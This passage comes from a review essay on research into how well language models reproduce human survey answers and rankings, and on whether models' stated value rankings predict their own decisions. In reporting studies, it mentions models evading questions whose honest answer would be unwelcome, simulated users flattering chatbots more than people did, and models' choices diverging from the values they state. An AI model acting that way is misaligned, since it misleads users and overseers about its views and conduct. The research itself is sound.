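No model did as well as the pooled human answers. Moon and colleagues write that every model fell between the two human baselines, but by their own figures the two lowest-ranked models did worse than the baseline that gives everyone the same average. Qwen3-VL 8B came closest to the human averages, with an error of 0.73 packs, but three models beat it on the full distribution, so averages alone would have been misleading.

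The pooled baseline is hard to beat because the promotions changed people's answers only a little and because it uses the answers the models had to predict. A researcher without human data couldn't compute it. Still, the comparison with the "everyone buys the average" row shows how much of the spread in people's answers most models missed.

Results for brand choice were much better. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014 from the human choices, compared with 0.074 for the pooled baseline. But the prompts stated each respondent's brand preferences as percentages, for example 50% for Shin Ramyun, so the researchers had supplied much of the variety in the answers. On whether to buy at all, four models answered yes every time. Their average error was only 4.8 points because people also nearly always bought something, but identical answers leave no variation to study.

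Asking for reasoning made the match slightly worse, raising the average divergence from 0.264 to 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with a set structure. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer and narrows the spread. The format of the persona mattered more. Divergence was 0.237 when the persona was given as structured data and 0.283 when the same facts were written in ordinary sentences. They did not test whether each persona answered like the person it was based on, so a simulated sample could have the right overall spread and still assign the big purchases to the wrong people.

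#### Customer twins built from Reddit posts

Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, gave their personas much more material. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. For each question, GPT-5.1 received one user's relevant posts and answered as that user's "digital twin". Without the posts, the twins gave similar answers regardless of which user they represented, so nearly all the variety came from the text the researchers supplied.

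Each twin chose between two monitors in the same 16 pairs. The researchers had also tried complete rankings, but GPT-5.1 often failed to follow the instructions and was less consistent. A logit fitted to all 3,200 choices gave these weights:

| Change | Weight | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| OLED to IPS Black panel | -0.774 | 0.044 |
| 4K to 8K resolution | -0.688 | 0.044 |
| 27 to 34 inches | 0.484 | 0.043 |
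| 120 to 240 Hz refresh rate | 0.376 | 0.043 |
| Standard to ultrawide screen | 0.033 | 0.042 |

The standard errors are about what 3,200 independent choices would give. But the choices come from 200 twins, one model and 16 pairs, and the pairs are the biggest problem. If GPT-5.1 is especially likely to choose one combination of features, all 200 twins will share that tendency, and adding more won't average it out. Even if the choices within a pair had an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be $1 + 0.05 \times 199$, or about 11. The standard errors would then be 3.3 times as large, around 0.14, and the weight for refresh rate would be less than three standard errors from zero.

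The regression also has a constant of 0.795, larger than any of the weights. Xuan and colleagues add it to the utility of every monitor, but in a regression on pairs, a constant normally measures the advantage of appearing on one side. If this one does, the monitor on that side would win 69% of the time against an equally good one, which looks like position bias.

Choices were consistent at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, so random sampling probably explains little of the error in this logit. The rest would come from differences between the twins and from the formula not fitting their choices, which the pooled analysis can't separate. A mixed logit with the twin as the unit could start to separate them, since each twin answered 16 questions.

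To check whether the twins resembled their users, Xuan and colleagues found 163 posts in which a user had stated a preference between two features, such as two types of panel. The twin saw only earlier posts and predicted the preference. They report an accuracy of 87.73%, which would be 143 correct answers, but they also give the number as 149, or 91%. Both figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing, but if most users of the forum prefer OLED, a single persona that always picks OLED would score well too. Giving each twin another user's posts would show how much of the accuracy depends on the user's own posts. The real users never made the 16 choices between monitors, so nobody knows whether the twins' weights, or the differences between twins, match those of the users.

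## Whether a model's rankings match those people give

Several studies have put the same questions to people and to language models. Whether the answers match depends on which of four standards the researcher applies:

- The model puts the alternatives in the same average order as people do.
- The model gives the attributes the same relative weights, such as the same number of dollars per minute of commuting.
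- Simulated people disagree with one another as much as real people do, and groups such as parents and non-parents differ by the same amount.
- Each simulated person gives the same answer as the real person it represents.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the next. For example, the job offers used earlier to explain preference weights were A ($60,000, 25-minute commute), B ($61,250, 40 minutes) and C ($50,000, 30 minutes). If people's average weights are 0.8 per $10,000 of salary and -0.4 per ten minutes of commuting, they rank the offers A, B, C and would give up $5,000 of salary to save ten minutes. A model with weights of 0.4 and -0.4 produces the same order, but its weights equate saving ten minutes with $10,000 of salary.

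Another model might match the average of $5,000 but miss the disagreement behind it. If half of the people would give up $8,000 and the other half $2,000, their average is the same as if every simulated person would give up exactly $5,000.

A model can reproduce the right amount of disagreement and still give the wrong answer for a given person. Suppose 70% of parents and 30% of other people belong to the $8,000 group, and a model assigns a random 70% of its simulated parents and 30% of the others to it. All the totals are right, but the model places a given person in the correct group only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time.

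Conversely, a model can predict a person's choices better than another person's choices would, even if the model's own answers never vary. If 71% of people prefer A to B, a model that always picks A will match a randomly chosen person 71% of the time. A second randomly chosen person will match the first only $0.71^2 + 0.29^2 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

### Rankings of 50 tasks by 781 people

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested whether a language model could work out a person's ranking from a short description of their tastes. They recruited 781 people on Prolific, where people earn money by completing surveys and other small tasks. Each person wrote a paragraph of advice to a friend who would choose tasks on their behalf. One wanted multiple-choice tasks that work on a phone, for example, and another wanted no tasks involving animals.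 Everyone then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and type of work, starting from a random order.

The model used each description to estimate a utility for every task. The researchers prompted the model for the probability $p$ at which the person would be indifferent between getting the task for certain and entering a lottery with a chance $p$ of their favourite task and $1-p$ of their least favourite. This probability is the task's utility, on a scale from 0 (least favourite) to 1 (favourite). Sorting the tasks by utility gives the model's ranking. The researchers left the favourite out of the comparison because it came from the person's own list.

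The model's rankings were clearly closer to people's than random orders were. This is a weak test, since ranking everyone's tasks by hourly pay might also do better than random orders. The match was closer for people who moved tasks around more while ranking (the number of moves had a correlation of -0.38 with disagreement with the model). Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that the model would match people better if they ranked more carefully. That is plausible, but people who put more effort into ranking may also have written more useful descriptions.

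The human rankings were certainly incomplete. Putting 50 randomly ordered tasks into a person's true order should take at least 39 moves on average, but the lists people submitted were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people moved their favourites to the top and left the middle of the list largely alone. Business students who ranked 31 company projects did the same, even though the ranking determined which project they would work on for a semester.

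This limits how well any model can score. Suppose someone carefully places their ten favourites and leaves the other 40 tasks in random order. Those 40 tasks form 780 of the 1,225 pairs, and even a model with perfect knowledge of the person's tastes would agree with only half of them. Its Kendall's tau with the person's list would be

$$\tau = \frac{1225 - 780}{1225} = 0.36$$

A low correlation with a long human ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong. Comparing only the top ranks or asking people to rank fewer things would be fairer.

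Rusak and colleagues got around the problem with a second experiment. Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose among up to three tasks. Each came from a simulated market in which 50 people competed for the 50 tasks. One market used people's own rankings, another used the model's utilities, and a third had each person apply for a single task. When the competitors wanted different things, about 45% of participants preferred the task from the single application and 35% preferred the one from people's own rankings, which leaves about 20% for the model's utilities. When the competitors wanted the same things, the model's share rose substantially.

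According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred the model's matches over simpler alternatives under heavy competition. This overstates the result, because the procedure based on people's own rankings was the most popular in that condition. The experiment also changes both the source of the preferences and the rules of the market at the same time. Running the same market with each person's own ranking and then with the model's would show which source describes people better.

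### Four chatbots, ranked by people and by GPT-4o

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots side by side and then rank them. Each person did this four times, on different subjects. All four chatbots were versions of Llama: an ordinary one, one the researchers trained further on many people's preferences, one they also tailored to the individual, and one given a description of the user in its prompt.

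GPT-4o then played each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one condition, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it talked to the chatbots itself before ranking them.

| | GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's Plackett-Luce weights | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
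| Average Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same first choice | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The last column compares each person's ranking with the order implied by their ratings of the same conversations.

GPT-4o matched people's average order well. The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because it compares two sets of only four weights. In the reading condition, GPT-4o swapped the top two chatbots, though people barely distinguished between those two either.

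GPT-4o predicted individuals' rankings poorly. When it held its own conversations, it agreed with the person on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. It matched the person's first choice 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, the odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that the most popular chatbot came first in about a third of human rankings, so naming that chatbot for everyone would have predicted first choices about as well as simulating 530 different people.

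Position bias is one reason. In that condition, GPT-4o ranked the first-listed chatbot top in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed one top in 7.2%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the listing order for every trial, so the bias affected all four chatbots equally and largely cancelled out in the average ranking. In a single ranking, though, it could easily outweigh anything GPT-4o had inferred about the person.

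The conversations also differed. The real participants brought up abortion, immigration and Israel–Palestine, while the simulated ones tended to discuss subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, and the simulated conversations were much more like one another. GPT-4o therefore ranked different conversations from those the person ranked, which may explain part of the drop in tau from 0.22 to 0.11.

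The results were better for weights. Kirk and colleagues scored the chatbots' replies for several traits and estimated how each trait affected the odds of coming first. People and simulated users both favoured longer, more specific and more flattering replies, without significant differences between them. An extra 100 characters raised the odds by 15%. The two groups differed only on how much a chatbot behaved like a friend rather than a tool. Each extra point on that ten-point scale raised a chatbot's odds by 12% with people but lowered them by about 4% with simulated users.

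GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method of simulating people as relatively naive. The gap between average and individual results could be smaller with a newer model, but a study that reports only the average order wouldn't show whether it is.

### Choices between life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on choices between pairs instead of complete rankings. In spring 2025, they showed Americans pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described a whole life in three to five paragraphs, covering work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers randomly varied five details, including income and age at death. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble US adults. GPT-5.4 chose between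 the same pairs, either answering immediately with one letter or reasoning first.

| Whose choices | Same choice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 61% | 0.22 |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% | 0.33 |
| A person and GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% | 0.36 |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 74% | 0.49 |

The correlation here is roughly the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so it is comparable to Kendall's tau for a list of two.

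GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person did. To find out why, Abdel Haq and colleagues separated random answers from real differences in taste. They assumed that people follow their true preference with probability $s$ and otherwise pick at random. Two answers from the same person then correlate at $s^2$, so a correlation of 0.49 means $s$ is 0.70 and people answer at random 30% of the time. Without this noise, people would split 80 to 20 on the average pair.

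These numbers limit how well a model can do without knowing the individual. If it always picked the majority's favourite, its correlation with people's answers would be about 0.70 × (0.80 - 0.20), or 0.42. GPT-5.4's randomness lowers this limit to 0.38 for direct answers and 0.39 with reasoning. It scored 0.33 and 0.36, close to these limits, and Abdel Haq and colleagues couldn't rule out that it identified the majority's preference every time.

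So GPT-5.4 beat the human predictors because it reported the common view more reliably than any one person does. It needed no information about the person in question. The researchers repeated the test with each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children in the prompt, and again with their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and similar subjects. Neither version meaningfully improved the results.

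A model that does know the individual could score well above 0.4. If it always picked a person's true preference, it would correlate with their answers at 0.70 and agree with them 85% of the time. That is more than the 74% agreement between a person's own two answers, because the person's answers contain noise and the model's would not. Human self-consistency is therefore a useful baseline that a model can exceed, although Kirk and colleagues treat it as a ceiling.

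#### Trade-offs between income, longevity and hard work

The random variation in the stories also shows how much people and GPT-5.4 would pay, in income, for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. Dividing the published coefficients gives the following differences from the human trade-offs:

| Valued in income | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | about 45% higher | about 127% higher |
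| Avoiding hardship at work | about 32% lower | about 75% higher |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching their trade-offs, and the model that did best on one measure did not do best on the other. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking parts of a story, while trade-offs between things like income and longevity may rely more on intuition.

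For direct answers, neither difference is statistically significant, and the paper counts this as support for equal valuations. But the estimates are so imprecise that even a valuation 45% too high shows no significant difference. An error of that size would matter to anyone using the dollar amounts in a policy analysis.

The match was closer for the stories as a whole. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 basic stories was worth relative to the average one. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, human valuations explained 84% of the variation in its valuations, and if people valued one story above another by some amount of income, GPT-5.4 on average valued it higher by the same amount. When GPT-5.4 used reasoning, human valuations explained 58% of the variation.

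### Synthetic samples in opinion polls

A model can be good at picking which of two lives most people prefer but very bad at estimating the size of that majority, which an opinion poll also has to measure. People's answers split 71 to 29 on the average pair of life stories, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning repeated its own choice 94% of the time. A poll of 1,000 GPT-5.4 answers would therefore show near-unanimity on many questions that divide people.

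The Pew Research Center found similar problems when it tested digital twins of survey respondents in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

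A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still match the overall result. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and a model says yes for 95% of its simulated Democrats and 5% of its simulated Republicans. If the parties are equally large, the real and simulated totals are both 50%, so a researcher who checks only the total would miss that the model is wrong by 35 points within each party.

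Other tests come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the results. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that a synthetic system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points, and more data and bigger models didn't help.

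Elections provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with same-day polling averages as forecasts of the margin between the two main parties in 14 races. The typical error (the root mean square) was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for the polling averages. With so few races, one very large miss could account for the gap.

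#### Accuracy figures for digital twins

Reports about individual digital twins often sound more encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites results from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers.

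Relative accuracy needs a baseline, because guessing can also produce a high figure. In the life-story study, GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed with people 68% of the time and people agreed with themselves 74% of the time, so its relative accuracy was 91%. By the same calculation, another randomly chosen person would score 82% and a coin flip 67%. A twin's accuracy is evidence about the individual only if it beats always guessing the most common answer, not just chance.

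*AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on a study that found digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on.

### Why the results differ

The studies mostly apply different standards, so their results conflict less than the headlines make it seem. In tests of average preferences, GPT-5.4 did well at picking the more popular life story and GPT-4o at ordering four chatbots. The worst results come from tests of percentages, groups and individuals.

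Averaging greatly improves how well a model's rankings match people's. In the chatbot study, each of GPT-4o's rankings contained very little information about the person, but there were 1,855 of them, so even a weak tendency to prefer the same chatbots as people was enough to produce the right average order. But more rankings won't improve the prediction for any one person.

The topic also matters, and the THESEUS results show that some questions are much easier for models than others. One explanation is that pollsters have asked about presidential approval thousands of times, so the answer may be in a model's training data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* warns that much of the encouraging evidence comes from known experiments and surveys that may overlap with that data. However, Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that synthetic samples failed to replicate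 human response patterns on both political and non-political questions.

Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 before they published the human data, so memory of published results can't explain the life-story findings. They argue that novels, obituaries and online discussions contain a great deal of implicit information about which lives people envy. Learning from such text seems likely to work for old, widely shared preferences, and much less well for opinions about recent news. Presidential approval may be easy to predict when a persona mentions the person's party, because approval closely tracks party.

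Information about a person seems to help most when it is directly about what the researcher wants to predict. Rusak and colleagues gave their model people's own descriptions of the kinds of tasks they like, and Moon and colleagues, in their noodle experiment, gave the models each shopper's brand preferences as percentages. By contrast, marital status and general attitudes did little to help GPT-5.4 predict which life story someone would choose.

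A match between a model's rankings and a person's is weaker evidence of simulation when the persona already describes that person's tastes. If someone writes that they hate tasks longer than ten minutes, the model only has to understand that statement to rank short tasks first. Detailed personas are still useful, since a model that applies such a statement to thousands of new tasks could save the person a lot of work. To justify simulating people who haven't described their tastes, a researcher would need to show that the model can predict those tastes from known facts such as age and education.

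A model's age and size also affect how well its rankings match people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues got broadly similar results from GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and o3, but worse ones from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Age and size don't explain the whole difference between the life stories and the chatbots, since the studies also used different questions, personas and numbers of alternatives.

### Whether models share people's response habits

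People's answers to surveys depend partly on the order and wording of the questions. If models reacted to these in the same way, researchers might use their answers to test a questionnaire before showing it to anyone. So far, the evidence that models react this way is poor.

People and models often favour options in different positions. Participants in the chatbot study ranked the chatbot in the last position best in 28.6% of trials and the one in the first position best in 24.1%, while GPT-4o strongly favoured the first position. In the life-story study, the order of the two stories affected both people's choices and GPT-5.4's. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its order effect was about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large as people's and in the same direction. A model's order bias can evidently reverse when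 the researcher changes how it answers, so a correction based on people's order effects wouldn't work for it.

People who ranked 50 tasks left many of them near their starting places, probably because sorting them all was tedious. Models also sometimes return a long list in nearly the same order as the prompt, but they don't get bored, so the cause must be different. If a researcher shows a person and a model the same starting order, both rankings can stay close to it and therefore correlate, even if their preferences have nothing in common. Giving each a separately shuffled list prevents this.

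Older models also differed from people in how they responded to changes in wording. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) changed survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reordering the options or rephrasing the question. The models' answers mostly did not shift as people's do, but they did change in response to typing errors that left human answers unchanged. Those models are long out of date, so the test would have to be repeated to find out whether current ones behave the same way.

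People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Simulated people can be even more agreeable. In the chatbot study, the real participants averaged 1.18 on a ten-point scale of flattery and unwarranted agreement towards the chatbot, while GPT-4o's versions of them averaged 3.41. GPT-4o also avoided many of the divisive subjects that people raised freely, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

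This resembles social desirability bias, but the same remedies may not work. Survey researchers can promise anonymity or let people answer without an interviewer, and many people then answer more frankly. A promise of anonymity gives a language model no obvious reason to change its answer. To find out whether a model responds to the promise as people do, a researcher would have to ask both the same question, with and without the promise, and compare how much their answers change.

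## Whether stated rankings match the model's own decisions

A commuter may say in a survey that time matters more to her than money, but take the slow, toll-free road every morning. Economists call the survey answer a *stated preference* and the choice of road a *revealed preference*, and the two often differ.

A language model's stated rankings and its decisions are both text, so researchers disagree about where to draw the line between them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) draws it between the principles a model gives in reply to general questions and the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model answering a hypothetical scenario doesn't face the choice the scenario describes. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose.

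| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer to an abstract question | Which matters more, privacy or truthfulness? |
| Choice in a described scenario | Whether to report another AI's falsified trial results |
| Choice the model must carry out | Picking one of two questions, then answering it |
| Conduct when the prompt offers no choice | How good an essay is when a charity benefits from it |

The choice is binding because the model then carries out the task it picked, though nobody knows whether a tedious task is a burden to a model. Wang and colleagues found that the models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their estimate implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could rank honesty first among its values and still avoid these questions.

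### How the answer format changes the gap

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' abstract answers about values with their choices in scenarios. They took 16 values, such as Privacy, Care and Truthfulness, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models. For the stated ranking, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose between every pair of values in both orders and five wordings, for a total of 1,200 questions. For the revealed ranking, each model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled each action with the values that support it, and choosing an action counted as a win for those values.

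The stated and revealed rankings had a correlation of -0.115 for GPT-4o and -0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked Privacy 14th when asked, but first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, chance often produces correlations of this size (the usual 5% threshold is about 0.5 in either direction), so the results suggest no clear relationship rather than a reversed one. The revealed ranking is also hard to interpret because most actions are labeled with more than one value. A model can choose an action labeled Privacy because of the other values attached to it, or because the other action would break the law.

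*Mind the Gap* repeated the comparison with 24 models and varied the answer format. In the forced format, a model had to pick one of the two values or actions. In the open format, it could also answer that both were equal or that it depended. The researchers ran every model with settings that nearly eliminate randomness and left neutral answers out of the rankings.

When the format allowed them, neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated comparisons. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings changed with the format:

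| Stated values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Open | Forced | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Open | Open | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row supports the claim that models express preferences they don't have when forced to choose. Leaving out the forced answers to close comparisons made the stated ranking a better guide to a model's decisions in the dilemmas. If those answers had been good evidence of its behaviour, leaving them out should have made the ranking a worse guide. *Mind the Gap* used only pairs, but the same concern applies to complete rankings, because a list of 16 values orders all 120 pairs, including the roughly 58 on which even the most decisive model would have given a neutral answer.

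However, a model can give a neutral answer and still have strong preferences in particular cases. It might put privacy first when handling medical records and truthfulness first when writing a safety report, so "it depends" would be the right answer to the abstract question. Only "equal" suggests a real tie, and some models, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered that it depended. Wording may also explain part of the rise. The open questions asked which value should take priority when the two conflict, while some of the original forced questions asked which value was more important to the model.

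A researcher can test whether the forced format creates a preference by taking the pairs a model called neutral and making it choose within each pair, in both listing orders and several wordings. If the model picks Privacy over Care every time, it has a preference that did not show up in the open format. If its choice changes with the order, the preference comes from the format.

The low correlations in the last row of the table are weak evidence that models act against their stated values. *Mind the Gap* excluded only models with more than 99% neutral answers. A model at that limit gives about 12 decisive answers to 1,200 questions, far too few to rank 16 values. Counting only decisive answers can also distort the stated ranking, because a value that wins its only decisive comparison has a win rate of 100% and ranks above one that wins 140 out of 150.

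*Mind the Gap* also tried to make models' decisions match their stated rankings by putting each model's ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow the ranking strictly in the dilemmas. A few small models, including Gemma-3-4B, became somewhat more consistent with their rankings, but many others, including the Claude models, became less consistent.

### When a choice has to be forced

Researchers still have a good reason to force choices. Nearly everyone approves of both honesty and helpfulness, so only a conflict between them shows which one a model puts first, as *Mind the Gap* acknowledges. Real decisions often force a choice too. An AI system that discovers falsified trial results either reports them or doesn't, and answering "it depends" leaves them unreported. A forced question is therefore appropriate when the model's eventual task will also force a choice, as long as the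 researcher finds out which answers were close.

One remedy is to allow ties and keep them in the analysis, as Karnysheva and colleagues do. A prompt for a complete ranking can let the model give several alternatives the same rank.

Offering a neutral option doesn't guarantee that a model will use it correctly, though. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) added "none of the above" to selection problems. None of the four models chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. These problems had correct answers, unlike questions about values, but the results suggest that a model may fail to report a tie even when the format allows it.

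A researcher can check for this with a case where the user is known to be indifferent. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a user who doesn't care whether a finish is vivid or muted. The model has to report the user's preference as described, choose for the user, or choose with "indifferent" as an option. If its forced choices consistently favour muted finishes, that preference can't have come from the user.

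The alternatives can also include opting out. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* fits ratings to a model's choices between tasks and sets the rating of opting out to zero. Preference weights normally have no natural zero, but here a positive rating means that the model tends to choose the task over opting out.

Researchers can also ask a model how strong a preference is. One prompt in *Value Leakage* (2026) has the model rate an activity from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Dollar amounts are easier to interpret, but Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that they often contradict one another. They gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and both cost $300. When asked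 how much cheaper the second flight would have to be for the user to like both options equally, it should answer $80. The models' answers to the two kinds of question showed large and persistent disagreements. The study asked about a described user rather than the model's own preferences, but researchers who ask a model how strong its preferences are should also check the answers with a second type of question.

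### The costs implied by medical decisions

A researcher can also work out a model's priorities from its decisions and compare them with the priorities it states. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

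For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability of the condition and, in a separate query, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit to find the weights on a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

Suppose a model assigns a penalty of 4 to a missed diagnosis, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a deferral. At a 30% probability of disease, ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and diagnosing it has one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so deferring has the lowest. The model would rule out disease below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between. A researcher who sees decisions change at those two points can recover the ratios of the penalties but, as with any logit, not their overall size.

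The researchers also asked each model directly for the three costs. They then checked how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, predicted its actual decision:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
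| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models are substantially but imperfectly consistent and describe their own objectives poorly. A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs the costs carefully, however. In some cases the models deferred almost every time, and a model that always defers is perfectly consistent with any cost function that gives deferring a low enough cost. The fitted costs also have an advantage over the stated ones, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match the decisions.

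The questions don't fully support the second conclusion. The prompt asks what the relative costs "should be" in a system for diagnosing the condition, not which costs the model applies. A doctor could believe that a missed diagnosis should count for ten times as much as a false alarm and still not practise that way. Deferral also means different things in the two prompts. In the question about costs, it means sending the patient for further testing. In the decision prompt, the model only answers whether it can make a decision, so it may answer "no" because it is uncertain rather than because it judges that testing has a low cost. Asking the model to describe its own decisions, with the same definition of deferral, would be a fairer test.

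The last column of the table shows how much the fitted costs depend on the prompt. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability, the model's decisions became much more predictable, but the fitted costs also changed. The models deferred less, as if they now assigned deferral a higher cost. A cost function estimated without probabilities in the prompt may therefore not describe the same model's decisions in a clinic that supplies them.

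Yamin and colleagues also tested whether writing specific costs into the prompt changed the models' decisions to match. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort, and this happened most often with DeepSeek R1. Specifying costs still worked better than steering with 16 ranked values, perhaps because three numbers leave less room for interpretation.

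### Implicit weights in hiring

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated preference weights without asking the model about its priorities. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the platform used. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and first name. They paired each profile with each of 16 project descriptions, and the model scored the chance of a hire from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 pairs.

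Because the attributes vary independently, a linear regression shows how much each one changes the score:

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | -2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | -1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | -0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | -0.5 |
| Bachelor's instead of master's degree | -0.06 |
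| Female name | +0.002, not significant |
| Arabic male name | +0.001, not significant |

The regression explains 90% of the variation in scores, so Gemini behaved much as if it added up points. Gemini also penalised daily rates below the client's budget, sometimes with the explanation that a low rate could indicate limited experience. The sizes of these effects depend partly on the values the researchers chose. The penalty for inexperience is based on candidates with one year of experience when the job required five, and a candidate with four years would probably have lost less.

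Average effects near zero can also hide differences in how the model treats each group. With a perfect match on everything else, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points, but the model penalised a lack of experience less for candidates with Arabic names. These differences are far smaller than the penalty for inexperience. In a second occupation, writing content for search engines, the model gave women significantly lower scores on average.

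A ranking design would show how the model decides between candidates who score about the same. Suppose Claire and Thomas have identical profiles apart from their names, and both score 7, so the scores show no effect of the name. If a client can hire only one of them, the model has to put someone first, and it might choose Thomas in 70% of shuffled lists. The forced ranking may exaggerate the difference in how the model rates the two candidates, but Claire would still get the job less often.

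Hoffmann and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with three profiles at a time. Skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation lost weight, and names and education gained weight. This suggests that a tool can look fair when it scores profiles but less fair when it ranks them. The evidence is preliminary, because the comparison uses the absolute size of each weight and so doesn't show which group benefits. The published prompt also still includes an instruction to give a score out of 10, so it is unclear whether the model ranked the profiles at all.

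A fuller study would collect complete rankings of four or more randomised profiles, shuffle the profiles' order in every run and fit a rank-ordered logit with terms for position. It could then express the value of each attribute in euros of daily rate, as long as it allowed for the penalty on low rates. Asking the model to rank the attributes by importance would add the stated preferences that the hiring study lacks.

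### Whether stated rankings predict advice and effort

The best evidence that complete rankings can predict behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) asked five unnamed frontier models for their preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. The models compared every pair and also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list, since they couldn't handle all 72 at once. The lists correlated with the pairwise results at 0.91 to 0.92. The models also sorted the names alphabetically almost without error, so they could follow the format.

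In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The advice closely followed the models' own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. The match between preferences and advice is much closer than the one Chiu and colleagues found for values, probably because both tasks used the same recipients and asked similar questions.

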